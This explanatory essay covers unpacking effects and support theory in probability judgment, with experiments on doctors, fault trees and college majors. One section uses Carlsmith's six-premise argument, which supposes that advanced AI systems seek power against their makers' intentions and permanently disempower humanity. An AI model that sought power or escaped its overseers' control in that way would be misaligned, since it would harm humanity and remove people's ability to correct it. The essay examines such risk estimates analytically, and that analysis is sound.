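# Unpacking effects and support theory in assigning probabilities to the steps of an argument

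## Events, descriptions and chains of premises

An unpacking effect is a change in the probability people give to an event when its description becomes more detailed. Unpacking a description means naming some or all of the event's parts, such as by replacing "death from natural causes" with "death from heart disease, cancer or another natural cause". The packed and unpacked descriptions cover exactly the same deaths, but people tend to give them different probabilities. The extra detail can raise or lower the probability they give. Psychologists have documented the effect since the 1970s, in experts as well as students.

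Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors a short account of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them assigned probabilities to two named illnesses and to "none of the above", a leftover category that researchers call the residual. The other half had a longer list, which named three more illnesses before "none of the above". The short list's residual covered the same possibilities as the last four items on the long list. The doctors with the short list gave the residual 50% on average, while those with the long list gave the four items a total of 69%.

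Each doctor saw only one list, so none of them gave contradictory answers. But the doctors received the lists at random and considered the same patient, so the 19-point difference came from the wording.

Probability theory rules out such a difference because it assigns probabilities to events, which are sets of possibilities, regardless of how they are described. This property is called extensionality, because logicians call the set that a description picks out the description's extension. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, give the example of "homicide" and "homicide by an acquaintance or homicide by a stranger". If every killer counts as one or the other, the two phrases have the same extension and must have the same probability. Some researchers call this requirement "description invariance", the term used in *Quantum cognition beyond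 Hilbert space II* (2016), which models these judgments with mathematics from quantum theory.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983) point out in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that people who know different things may properly give the same event different probabilities, and that probability theory supplies no correct value for most events outside games of chance. The theory only constrains how a person's probabilities fit together. It therefore allows either 50% or 69% for the young woman's residual, but it doesn't allow one person to hold both on the same evidence. A set of probabilities that obeys the theory's rules is called coherent.

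### The rules

The doctors' averages broke additivity, the rule that if several possibilities exclude one another, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Two dice can total 10 in three ways (4 and 6, 6 and 4, 5 and 5), each with probability 1/36, so the probability of a 10 is 3/36, or 1/12. The rule also holds when the outcomes aren't equally likely. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, the probability that the man in the next seat on a plane is unmarried equals the probability that he is a bachelor plus the probability that he is divorced or widowed. Someone who says 30% for bachelor and 15% for divorced or widowed is committed to 45% for unmarried, even if they would have given a different number when asked directly.

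An event is therefore at least as probable as any part of it. With two dice, a total of at least 10 has probability 6/36, so no part of that event, such as a total of exactly 10, can have a higher probability.

Exactly one of an event and its negation must occur, so their probabilities sum to 1. If the probability of rolling a total of 10 with two fair dice is 1/12, the probability of any other total is 11/12. People follow this rule rather well. When Redelmeier and colleagues asked one group of medical students how likely a heart attack patient was to survive his hospital stay, and another group how likely he was to die during it, the average answers were 78% and 21%. People seem to go wrong when there are more than two possibilities and the question leaves some of them unnamed.

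A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming another is true. Formally, P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A). Once the first die has come up 6, the total can be 10 only if the other die shows a 4, so the probability of a 10 rises from 1/12 to 1/6.

Rearranging that formula, and applying it repeatedly, gives the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

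A bag holds ten balls, six of them red. If someone draws three without putting any back, the probability that all three are red is 6/10 × 5/9 × 4/8, which is 1/6, or about 17%. Someone who ignored the earlier draws and used 6/10 each time would get about 22%, which is too high because each red ball drawn leaves a smaller share of red balls in the bag. The same mistake makes the answer too low when an early success makes later ones more likely.

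People mostly don't do this arithmetic when they judge how likely something is, even though it is easy. Tversky and Kahneman argue that they rely instead on what comes easily to mind, or on how well a case fits a stereotype. Either way, they can judge a class to be less likely than a smaller class it contains. Students given a minute to write down seven-letter words ending in "-ing" produced 6.4 on average. Others, asked for seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, produced only 2.9, although every "-ing" word qualifies. When students estimated how often such words appear in four pages of a novel, the median was 13.4 for the "-ing" words and 4.7 for words with "n" in sixth place. Words are easier to recall by that ending than by their sixth letter alone. Results like these led Tversky and Koehler (1994) to propose, in *Support Theory*, that people assign probabilities to descriptions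 of events rather than to the events themselves.

### Listing ways and splitting into steps

People can mean two different things by breaking an event into parts. Listing ways divides the event into alternatives, any one of which would bring it about. This is an "or" split, and additivity governs it. Splitting into steps is an "and" split, which divides the event into conditions that must all hold, so the chain rule applies.

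Most events allow both. Suppose a parcel is due, and the event is that it arrives by Friday. One can list ways by day:

- it arrives on Wednesday or earlier: 10%
- it arrives on Thursday: 20%
- it arrives on Friday: 24%

The sum is 54%. Or one can split the same event into steps:

- the shop hands the parcel to the courier in time: 90%
- given that, the courier gets it to the local depot in time: 80%
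- given both, the driver finds someone at home by Friday: 75%

The product is also 54%, as it has to be for anyone whose numbers are coherent.

Dividing a way or a step more finely shouldn't change the total probability. Thursday's 20% might become 12% for the morning and 8% for the afternoon, and the courier's 80% might become 90% for reaching the region and about 89% for getting from there to the depot. The parts of a way need lower probabilities than the whole because they are added, while the parts of a step need higher ones because they are multiplied. Someone who adjusts too little will therefore overestimate the total in the first case and underestimate it in the second. Assigning 15% to each half of Thursday raises the total from 54% to 64%, while assigning 80% to each half of the courier's job lowers it from 54% to 43%. Both mistakes feel like reasonable caution about a question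 one hasn't thought through.

Negating the outcome turns each of the two operations into the other. The steps the parcel needs in order to arrive also give a list of ways for it not to arrive. The shop may be late (10%), the shop may be on time but the courier late (90% × 20%, or 18%), or both may be on time but nobody is home when the driver calls (90% × 80% × 25%, also 18%). These add up to 46%, which leaves the 54% chance that the parcel arrives. So whether an argument lists ways or splits into steps depends partly on which outcome its author chose to ask about.

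### Carlsmith's six premises

Much of the debate about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence uses arguments that split into steps. This section uses the best-known example, from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). Joseph Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to assess how likely it is that, by 2070, AI systems seeking power against their makers' intentions will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

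Carlsmith's argument is a chain of premises. He gives each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true, then multiplies the probabilities. The argument concerns what he calls APS ("advanced, planning, strategically aware") systems. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand how gaining power over people would help those plans. The first two columns of the table give his premises in brief and his original probabilities, and the other two are calculated from those probabilities.

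| Premise (all by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far | Probability that the chain first fails here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 13% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
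| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5%. This is a product estimate, which comes from multiplying the probabilities of the premises. A direct estimate is the number a person gives when asked only about the conclusion. The last column reverses the argument by listing six ways this particular catastrophe might fail to happen. Its entries sum to about 95%.

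He asks readers to treat the figures as very tentative. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations were fresh in his mind. Multiplying low-end and high-end values for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%. He would also add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. In a May 2022 note, he wrote that his estimates had changed since he made the work public and that his overall figure was now above 10%.

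Carlsmith saw that the number of premises might itself affect the answer. If people are generally reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, every extra premise will tend to drag the product down. He notes as well that a very short argument, or a direct forecast of the conclusion, can hide how many things have to go wrong together. As a check he restated the argument in three premises:

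- APS systems become feasible: 65%
- safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones: 35%
- the dangerous ones, once deployed, disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale: 20%

The product is again about 5%. He also wrote versions that ask about avoiding the catastrophe, and these come to about 95%.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Carlsmith deliberately tried to keep his probabilities consistent across the versions and says he had grown used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. Somebody who met the three-premise argument first might have reached a different probability. Even his own versions are slightly inconsistent before rounding. The three-premise argument leaves out the condition about strong incentives, so it covers every scenario in the six-premise argument and more. It should therefore be at least as probable, but its probability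 comes out at 4.6%, against 5.1% for the six-premise argument. The discrepancy hardly matters for the conclusion when the inputs are this rough, but it violates extensionality despite his efforts to be consistent.

The choice of which outcome to split into steps could matter more than the number of premises. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith frames the problem as avoiding a catastrophe rather than reaching a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, which may bias readers towards low estimates. On the alternative framing, safety requires several things to go right, and catastrophe can come about in any of several ways. A coherent judge would give the same probability under either framing. The doctors at Stanford were not coherent in this way when they judged a list of illnesses, and Carlsmith's premises concern events decades away,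 for which nobody has a track record. It is therefore unclear how far estimates like his 5% depend on how the argument was divided into steps.

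## How support theory and its rivals explain judged probabilities

How people arrive at a probability determines whether wording shifts their estimate, and in which direction. According to support theory, they weigh the evidence for whatever a description brings to mind. On the main rival accounts, they reason roughly as probability theory requires, but from unreliable memories or small samples. Both approaches can explain why people tend to give the parts of an event more total probability than the whole. Their predictions differ when someone merely adds detail to a question.

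### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler call a description of an event a "hypothesis." Each hypothesis A has a support value s(A), a positive number that represents how strong the evidence for A looks to the person judging. Narens, in *A Foundation for Support Theory Based on a Non-Boolean Event Space*, quotes Tversky and Koehler's examples of what support may reflect: hard data such as homicide rates, how well someone's personality fits the stereotype of an accountant, how easily past oil spills come to mind, or an argument, such as that a guilty man wouldn't have reported the crime.

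A judgment compares the focal hypothesis, whose probability the question asks for, with an alternative. If exactly one of the two is true, the rule is:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The judged probability is the focal hypothesis's share of the total support. Suppose a parcel is late, and either the courier or the shop is at fault, but not both. Say "the courier is at fault" has a support of 4 and "the shop is at fault" has a support of 6. The courier's probability is then 4/10, or 40%, and the shop's is 6/10, or 60%. The two probabilities sum to 1 whatever the support values are, because the denominator of both fractions is the total support. This property is called binary complementarity.

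So far nothing makes wording matter. That takes a further assumption, about how support changes as a description becomes more detailed. "The courier is at fault" is a packed description. An unpacked version would be "the courier's van broke down, the courier sent the parcel to the wrong depot, or the courier made some other mistake". Tversky and Koehler assumed in 1994 that the unpacked version has at least as much support as the packed one, and that its support equals the sum of the supports its parts would have if the person considered them separately. Narens reports that Rottenstreich and Tversky then found cases where the equality failed, so in 1997 they relaxed it:

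s(packed) ≤ s(unpacked) ≤ sum of the parts' supports

Implicit subadditivity is the assumption that s(packed) ≤ s(unpacked), so naming the parts can add support but never remove it. Explicit subadditivity is the assumption that s(unpacked) is no greater than the sum of the parts' separate supports, so people see at least as much total evidence for the named parts when they consider them separately as when they consider them together.

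Suppose that unpacking the courier's fault, the focal hypothesis, raises its support from 4 to 6, and that its three kinds have supports of 3, 2 and 2 when considered separately, for a sum of 7. With the shop's support at 6, unpacking the courier's fault raises its judged probability from 4/10, or 40%, to 6/12, or 50%. If the question instead unpacks only the shop's faults, raising the shop's support from 6 to 8, the courier's probability falls to 4/12, or 33%, even though the event is the same in all three questions.

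Koehler and colleagues suggest two causes, memory and attention. Naming a part may remind people of a possibility they would have overlooked, or it may give more weight to one they already had in mind. If memory were the only cause, naming obvious possibilities would have no effect, because nobody needs reminding of them.

Many experiments conflate the two inequalities. For instance, the 19-point gap between the two groups of hospital doctors is the difference between the probability one group gave to a packed residual and the sum of the probabilities the other gave to its parts, so it could come from implicit subadditivity, explicit subadditivity or both. According to Narens, researchers have found that explicit subadditivity is sizeable and robust, but the evidence that naming parts raises support by itself is much weaker.

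### The discount on everything else

Many questions have more than two possible answers, and people usually judge one answer against a residual that contains all the others. Koehler and colleagues define a discounting weight, w, as the support for the residual divided by the sum of the supports of the possibilities inside it:

s(residual) = w × (sum of the supports of the possibilities in the residual)

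The weight w lies between 0 and 1 because of subadditivity. A weight of 1 means that people give the packed possibilities as much support as they would get in total if listed separately, and a weight of 0.5 means that people give them half as much.

Suppose a student majors in exactly one of four subjects, each with support 2, and w is 0.5. The residual for any one subject has support 0.5 × 6 = 3, so that subject gets 2/(2 + 3), or 40%. The four probabilities therefore total 160%. If w were 1, each would be 25%. The total can never fall below 100%, because packing the competitors together can only increase the share of the hypothesis being judged.

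Koehler and colleagues ran almost this experiment. They told 115 Stanford students and staff that students at another university were each majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and named one course each student had taken. For each course, the participants judged how likely a student who had taken it was to be in each major. Only seven of the 115 had totals of 100% or less across the four majors.

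When people judge one specific hypothesis against another, the two probabilities typically sum to about 100%. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, point out that a general bias towards whatever the question asks about would push this sum over 100%. The excess over 100% in other cases seems to come from packing several competitors together.

Support also differs from probability in that it can rise for every hypothesis at once. A clue may make all the suspects in a murder look guiltier, although their probabilities must still sum to 1. Koehler and colleagues proposed that such evidence makes people discount the residual more, and modelled this with a straight line:

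w = 1 − b × s(focal hypothesis), where b is a positive constant

The idea is that people don't think through the competitors one by one when the focal hypothesis is strong. With b at 0.1 and four majors that each have a support of 2, w is 0.8 and the total is about 118%. If each has a support of 5, w falls to 0.5 and the total rises to 160%. Koehler and colleagues call this rise the enhancement effect. They found it in their experiment, where totals were higher for a statistics or Western civilisation course, which suits any social scientist, than for French literature or modern physics. In another of their studies, which Brenner and Koehler describe, totals for five murder suspects rose when the story gave more incriminating information about each.

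Without these tests, support theory would be hard to refute. Nobody observes support directly, and if every residual can have its own weight, the theory predicts little more than that the judged probabilities total at least 100%. To measure support independently, Koehler and colleagues had 46 other students rate how closely each course related to each major. The pairing of statistics with economics scored 8.73 out of 10, while physics with sociology scored 1.63. The straight-line model fitted the judgments well.

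Brenner and Koehler went further and gave each possibility within a residual its own weight. In an election, for example, a person judging the incumbent's chances might neglect a weak challenger more than a strong one. Their model accounted for nearly all the variation in the judgments from four experiments. The weights depended on both the possibility and the residual that contained it, so a single discount for "something else" is only an approximation.

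### Noisy memories and small samples

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, explain how judged probabilities can total more than 100% without using the concept of support. In their model, a person estimates a probability by counting remembered cases, but misreads each case with a small probability d. Suppose someone remembers 100 days, 5 of them rainy, and d is 10%. On average, they correctly count 4.5 of the rainy days and mistake 9.5 of the 95 dry days for rainy ones, so they put the chance of rain at 14% rather than 5%.

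Let p be the probability the person would give if they never misread a case. Then:

average judgment = (1 − d)p + d(1 − p) = (1 − 2d)p + d

The formula pulls judgments towards 50%. An event with p = 5% is judged 14% likely, one with p = 95% is judged 86% likely, and one with p = 50% is still judged 50% likely. Psychologists had long observed this avoidance of extreme probabilities, which they call conservatism.

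Now take n possibilities that exclude one another and leave nothing out. Their error-free probabilities sum to 1, so the average judgments sum to:

(1 − 2d) × 1 + nd = 1 + (n − 2)d

With two possibilities, the extra term vanishes and the judged probabilities sum to 1, which is binary complementarity, because misreading adds as much to one probability as it takes from the other. Each possibility beyond the second adds d to the sum. If d is 10%, four possibilities total 120% and seven total 150%.

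The same algebra applies to an event that isn't certain to happen. If it has n parts, their average judgments add up to (n − 1)d more than the average judgment of the whole. The parcel had a 10% chance of arriving by Wednesday, a 20% chance on Thursday and a 24% chance on Friday. With d at 10%, the average judgments of these parts are 18%, 26% and about 29%, which add up to 73%. The average judgment of the whole event, with p = 54%, is about 53%.

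Costello and Watts see it as an advantage of their model that binary complementarity follows from the way errors work, whereas Tversky and Koehler had to assume it. The objection is fair but limited. Support theory's rule guarantees that complementary judgments sum to 100% but gives no psychological reason for it. Costello and Watts also criticise an older memory model, Minerva-DM, in which people count cases that only resemble the event. Counting those cases can only raise estimates, so the model explains totals above 100% but not why two complementary judgments sum to 100%.

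Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, arrive at the same formula by a different route. In their model people recall or imagine N cases, count the S cases in which the event happens, and then hedge. Someone who has seen a single throw at a fairground coconut, and saw it hit, shouldn't conclude that throws always hit. They do better to begin with a mild expectation that either result is possible, equivalent to having already seen β hits and β misses. Their estimate is then:

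(S + β) / (N + 2β)

With β = 1, one hit in one throw gives an estimate of 2/3 rather than 100%. The average estimate is again (1 − 2d)p + d, now with d = β / (N + 2β), so the derivation of 1 + (n − 2)d carries over unchanged. With eight cases (N = 8) and β = 1, d is 10%, the same as when one memory in ten is misread.

On this account, though, the pull towards 50% is a sensible correction for having few cases to go on. It makes individual estimates more accurate on average but makes sets of them incoherent. Zhu and colleagues caution that a person who applies the same correction to every question has inconsistent expectations, because treating every probability as equally likely for each of two parts is incompatible with doing so for the whole.

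The model in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* can also produce this pattern. It assumes that people mix the support for an event with a prior belief that all the classes they are considering are equally likely. When a question has two classes, the equal share is 50%, so the mixture pulls judgments towards 50%, as misreading does.

### Telling the accounts apart

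*Contrasting stochastic and support theory accounts of subadditivity* (Bearden, Fox and Wallsten, 2008), for example, compares these accounts directly. Because all the accounts predict totals above 100%, such comparisons have to test other predictions. The table shows where support theory and the simplest noise model agree and differ. The noise column also applies to the Bayesian sampler if people draw the same number of cases for every question.

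| Situation | Support theory | Noise with a constant d |
|---|---|---|
| Two complementary judgments | Sum to 100% | Sum to 100% on average |
| Separate judgments of n exclusive and exhaustive possibilities (n > 2) | Sum to 100% or more, depending on w | Sum to 1 + (n − 2)d |
| A question names parts of the focal event but asks for one number | Judgment stays the same or rises | No change on average |
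| New evidence favours every possibility | Total rises, if people discount strong hypotheses' competitors more | Total stays the same |

The best evidence for the noise model comes from sums in which the errors should cancel. Probability theory requires that P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0 for any two events. People misjudge all four terms, but if each judgment contains the same error term d, the two added and the two subtracted should cancel, leaving an average of zero. In two experiments, Costello and Watts found averages very close to that. They also tested expressions that should leave exactly one d, and the remainder was about the same size in each. Support theory gives no reason to expect this regularity. Zhu and colleagues report that later work found predictable departures from zero for particular pairs of events. Noise theorists explain these by assuming that people make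 more errors on combined events than on simple ones.

The enhancement effect is evidence against a constant d. If d were constant, the judged probabilities of the four majors would add up to 1 + 2d whichever course the student took, but the total was higher for the typical courses. A defender could let d vary, but the obvious way to do so seems to predict the opposite pattern. People presumably recall fewer sociologists who took physics than sociologists who took statistics, and in the Bayesian sampler fewer cases mean a larger d, which would make the total larger for physics.

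Some totals also look too large for noise alone to explain. Narens cites a study in which Redelmeier and colleagues asked doctors in Tel Aviv about four exhaustive outcomes for a patient, and the average judgments summed to 164%. Noise alone would produce that total only if the misreading rate d were 32%, which is hard to call small. Even an outcome the doctors knew to be impossible would then get an average judgment of 32%.

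Binary complementarity can't distinguish between the accounts, and it may be less secure than they all assume. *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity of Perceived Certainty* argues that a numerical scale encourages people to balance the two sides. Asking someone to divide 100 points between two hypotheses draws attention to the one the question didn't mention. People's underlying feelings of certainty may therefore be out of balance even when their numbers sum to 100%. Koehler and colleagues' instructions were even more explicit, telling participants that a 35% chance of one major meant a 65% chance of some other. Castillo, Li and Sanborn (2026), in *The samplr package*, cite several studies in which complementary judgments summed to more than 100%, which neither support theory's basic rule nor symmetrical noise allows.

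Misreading and hedging are hard to tell apart because they predict the same average judgments for simple events, but their predictions differ for conditional probabilities. In the Bayesian sampler, Zhu and colleagues assume that people judge conditional probabilities like any others, so the average is (1 − 2d) × P(A given B) + d. In the noise model, people divide one noisy count by another, which gives a more complicated formula. Zhu and colleagues compared the two models in two experiments, the first of which asked about pairs of closely related weather descriptions such as "icy" and "frosty". The Bayesian sampler predicted the average judgments better. Which model better fitted the spread of individual answers depended on how many cases the researchers assumed people drew.

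The sharpest disagreement with support theory concerns a single question that names some parts and asks for one number. In Costello and Watts's model, a remembered death from cancer counts as a death from natural causes whether or not the question mentions cancer, and people misread it equally often either way, so naming parts doesn't change the average judgment. The prediction changes if "or" descriptions cause more errors. If the error rate d rises from 10% to 15%, the average judgment goes from 34% to 36% for an event with a probability of 30%, and from 66% to 64% for one with a probability of 70%. Unpacking would then slightly raise judgments of unlikely events and slightly lower judgments of likely ones, regardless of which parts the question named.

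Judged probability does seem to depend on which parts a question names. Castillo and colleagues report that people give lower probabilities when a question includes unlikely examples than when it includes likely ones. Zhu and colleagues explain this by dropping the assumption that people draw cases at random. If a question asks whether someone is "a tax, corporate, patent, or other type of lawyer", the named specialities affect where the mental search begins. Common specialities make further cases easy to find and raise the estimate, but rare ones can start the search where few cases come to mind and lower it. Support theory rules out a fall below the packed judgment, because its inequality requires s(unpacked) to be at least s(packed).

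## Experiments in which listing possibilities raises the probability

The idea that a more detailed description gains support came from experiments, some of them older than support theory. The best known uses a fault tree, a diagram of what could go wrong with a machine. Each main branch is a type of failure, and the smaller branches under it are possible causes. Engineers use fault trees to judge how safe a complex system is, so it matters whether they notice when a tree leaves something out.

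### A car that won't start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012; first published in 1978) tested this in *Fault Trees* with the reasons a car might fail to start. The full tree had seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine, mischief or vandalism, and "all other problems". People estimated what share of starting failures belonged under each branch. Others did the same with a pruned tree that lacked three of the six named branches.

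Ignition failures are just as likely when the tree has no ignition branch, but they then belong under "all other problems". The probability people assign to that category should therefore increase by the total that people with the full tree assigned to the missing branches. It increased by much less.

| Tree | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had, going by the full tree |
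|---|---|---|
| Full | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Without starting system, ignition and mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Without battery, fuel system and engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |

With the first pruned tree, "all other problems" should have gained 39 percentage points, but it gained only about 6. The other 33 points went to the branches that people could still see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43%.

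Experienced garage mechanics made a smaller version of the same mistake. When their tree lacked three branches, their estimate for "all other problems" grew about half as much as it should have. Researchers now call this failure pruning bias. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject of a fault tree were more accurate than people who knew less, but they also failed to adjust fully for the missing branches.

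Fischhoff and colleagues also split one branch into two, which made people judge that type of failure more important. Adding detail to the tree had only small effects. The share people assign to a type of failure therefore seems to depend more on how many main branches it occupies than on how much detail the tree gives about it.

The "should have" column comes from the answers of the people who saw the full tree, and nobody compared those answers with repair records. The experiment therefore shows that the two groups disagree, but not which of them is closer to the truth. Part of the gap could also arise because some faults fit under more than one heading. A person who finds no branch for the starting system might reasonably file a corroded cable under "battery". But this seems unlikely to account for 33 of the 39 points, since mechanics know where faults belong and still missed half of the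 adjustment.

### Causes of death and numbers of children

Participants in the fault-tree study divided up a fixed total, so one branch's share could rise only if another's fell. In Tversky and Koehler's experiments in *Support Theory*, people judged possibilities separately, and their answers did not have to add up to a fixed total.

In one of these experiments, students estimated how likely it was that a randomly chosen death had a particular cause. Their average estimate for natural causes was 58%. Their average estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%, even though these three categories together cover exactly the same deaths as natural causes.

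Some students instead estimated the percentage of all deaths that had each cause, which psychologists call a frequency judgment. Tversky and Koehler found subadditivity in both kinds of judgment, but less in frequency judgments. Koehler and colleagues later found the same difference with 170 Stanford undergraduates, in a variant of their study of college majors. Some of the students judged the probability that a particular person who had taken a statistics course was majoring in each of the four social sciences, and the averages added up to 187%. Others estimated what percentage of the social scientists on the course had each major, and those averages added up to 161%. For a French literature course, the totals were 157% for probability and 111% for frequency.

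A likely reason is that a question about a whole class brings the other students to mind. Anyone who says that 47% of the class study economics can see that only 53% are left for everything else. A question about one student named Greg doesn't remind people of this. Thinking in frequencies didn't remove the problem, however, since even the lowest of the four totals was above 100%.

Another possible explanation for all these results is that people treat the question as a hint. If a researcher asks about deaths from cancer, people naturally suppose the researcher picked cancer for a reason, perhaps because it is common. Raising the estimate would then be a sensible response to new information.

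Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with exactly that many children. The digit was arbitrary, so people knew the researchers hadn't chosen it for a reason. The average estimates for the ten digits still added up to more than 100%, which is impossible for the true percentages because no couple can have both two children and three.

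The result counts strongly against the hint explanation, but it doesn't favour support theory over the idea that people misread their memories. The ten digits cover nearly all couples, so with an error rate of 10%, the noise model predicts a total of about 180%, even if what people think of when they read the question doesn't change.

### Evidence that favours every possibility

The enhancement effect, in which evidence that fits every possibility raises the total of their probabilities, is harder to explain by constant noise. Koehler and colleagues designed their main experiment to keep participants from noticing inconsistencies in their answers. Each of the 115 participants answered 16 questions, one for every pairing of four courses with four majors. The researchers mixed up the order and changed the student's first name from one question to the next, so nobody judged all four majors for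 the same student. This may be why only seven participants kept their totals to 100% or less. The table compares the totals with the separate group's ratings of how closely each course related to each major, averaged over the four majors.

| Course the student took | Average relatedness to the majors (0 to 10) | Total probability of the four majors |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 7.3 | 218% |
| Western civilisation | 6.5 | 196% |
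| French literature | 2.8 | 161% |
| Modern physics | 2.0 | 142% |

The ratings can be used to test the straight-line rule, w = 1 − b × s(focal hypothesis). The best-fitting value of b was 0.107. In one example, participants judged how likely a student who took statistics was to major in psychology. Psychology's relatedness to statistics was rated 7.33, so w is 1 − 0.107 × 7.33, or about 0.22. The ratings for the other three majors sum to 21.71, and multiplying that sum by w gives about 4.7. The predicted probability is 7.33/(7.33 + 4.7), or 61%. Participants' average answer was 59%.

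For a student who took physics, psychology's rating was only 2.28 and w rises to about 0.76. The other majors' ratings sum to 5.79, or about 4.4 after the discount, so the predicted probability of psychology is 34%. Participants gave 35%. Over all 16 pairings, predicted and actual judgments correlated at 0.94, compared with 0.62 using a single fixed discount.

Some participants may sometimes have confused the question with its reverse, but that can't fully explain their high numbers. Many social scientists take statistics, so someone who confuses "how many statistics students major in economics?" with "how many economics majors take statistics?" will give high numbers for every major. Koehler and colleagues therefore put the second question to 35 other students. If people couldn't tell the two questions apart, they would give about the same answers to both. Answers to the second question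 were higher than answers to the first for the two typical courses, and lower for the two unusual ones.

Another of their experiments tested this more directly by adding evidence instead of replacing it. Participants first read that Greg, a social science student, had taken a philosophy course on logic. The probabilities they assigned to his four possible majors totalled 148%. In one version, they then read that he had also studied comparative government, worked with disabled children, worked at an investment bank and taken an interest in class differences. Each of these facts suggests a different major, and together they don't favour any major much. The total rose to 188%. Yet the longer description is less likely to be true of a student in any major, because every added fact must also be true. If participants had been judging how probable the description was for each major, they should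 have lowered their answers.

Koehler and colleagues also found the effect with two crime stories, each with four suspects, exactly one of whom was guilty. As the stories developed, the total probability assigned to the suspects rose from 167% to 194% in an embezzlement case and from 143% to 181% in a murder case. The only suspect whose probability fell was an artist in the murder story, who acquired an alibi. The straight-line rule performed less well here. Its predictions correlated better with the judgments than those of a fixed discount, but they were further off on average, and the data were compatible with b being zero. The evidence for the enhancement effect is therefore much stronger than the evidence for this formula.

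Koehler and colleagues also describe an earlier murder-mystery study by Robinson and Hastie, in which the totals were much larger. Each participant judged every suspect, which ought to have made the inconsistency obvious, but the probabilities still added up to about 150% with no incriminating clues, 250% with two and 430% with four. When a clue incriminated one suspect, people tended to raise that suspect's probability without changing the others.

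More information doesn't always have this effect. In a study by Peterson and Pitz, which Koehler and colleagues also discuss, people judged the probability that a baseball team would win fewer than 80, 80 to 88, or more than 88 games in a season. The three probabilities totalled 126% when people had one statistic about the team, 161% with two and 186% with three. But the total rose only when the statistics conflicted, as when a team batted well and pitched badly. Koehler found something similar after training people on 240 imaginary patients, each with one of three strains of flu. The probabilities people gave the three strains totalled 128% when a patient's symptoms pointed to more than one strain, and 107% when they pointed to one or none.

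On a contested question, where each possibility has some facts in its favour, learning more can push the total of someone's probabilities further above 100% instead of bringing it closer. Clear evidence doesn't seem to make the total worse.

### Naming the parts or judging them separately

These experiments measure two different things, although people often call all the results "the unpacking effect". In some, people read a question that names the parts of an event, then give one probability for the whole event. In others, people give a separate probability for each part, and the researcher adds them up.

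People can be asked how likely it is that a death was a homicide, or how likely it is that it was a homicide by an acquaintance or a stranger. They give a single number in both cases, so any difference between the answers comes from naming the parts. They can also be asked about homicide by an acquaintance and homicide by a stranger separately, and the two answers added. Rottenstreich and Tversky used this example in 1997, when they relaxed support theory so that separate judgments could produce more total support than one question naming the same parts.

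In the causes-of-death experiment, the students who judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes had the parts named for them and also judged each part separately. We can't tell from the comparison how much of the 15-point gap came from naming the parts and how much came from judging them separately.

The experiment with Greg gives a rough idea of the effect of unpacking, because Koehler and colleagues varied the wording of the alternative. For example, most participants judged the probability that Greg majored in economics "rather than another social science", while a smaller group judged the probability that he majored in economics rather than political science, psychology or sociology. Both groups also answered about a second student, Lisa. The "mixed evidence" rows refer to extra facts that each favoured a different major, and the "shared evidence" rows to extra facts that suited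 all four.

| Student and evidence | Total, rivals unnamed | Total, rivals named |
|---|---|---|
| Greg, one course | 148% | 134% |
| Greg, shared evidence | 168% | 159% |
| Greg, mixed evidence | 188% | 153% |
| Lisa, one course | 138% | 127% |
| Lisa, shared evidence | 163% | 135% |
| Lisa, mixed evidence | 170% | 148% |

Naming the rivals lowered the total in all six cases, as support theory predicts. On average, the total fell from about 163% to 143%, which removed roughly a third of the excess over 100%. The typical judgment of a single major fell by only 5 points, from 41% to 36%.

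The remaining two-thirds of the excess is more surprising, because these participants saw all three rivals named in the question and still gave the four majors far too much probability in total. Assuming for simplicity that the four majors had equal support, a judgment of 41% implies that the unnamed rivals got about half the support they would have had separately, and a judgment of 36% implies that the named rivals got about 60%. Forgetfulness can't explain much of this, because both groups had been told which four subjects counted as social sciences. People seem to weigh the rivals as a group even when they can see each one.

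Only 31 people saw the rivals by name, compared with 151 who didn't, so the one-third figure is approximate. The experiment also unpacked only the alternative, and unpacking the focal hypothesis may not have an equal effect. But the result fits the wider pattern, in which adding up separate judgments produces a larger and much more dependable effect than listing possibilities within a single judgment. Costello and Watts, who reject support theory's explanation, accept that people's estimates for the parts of an event reliably add up to more than their estimate for the whole, and that the gap widens as the number of parts grows.

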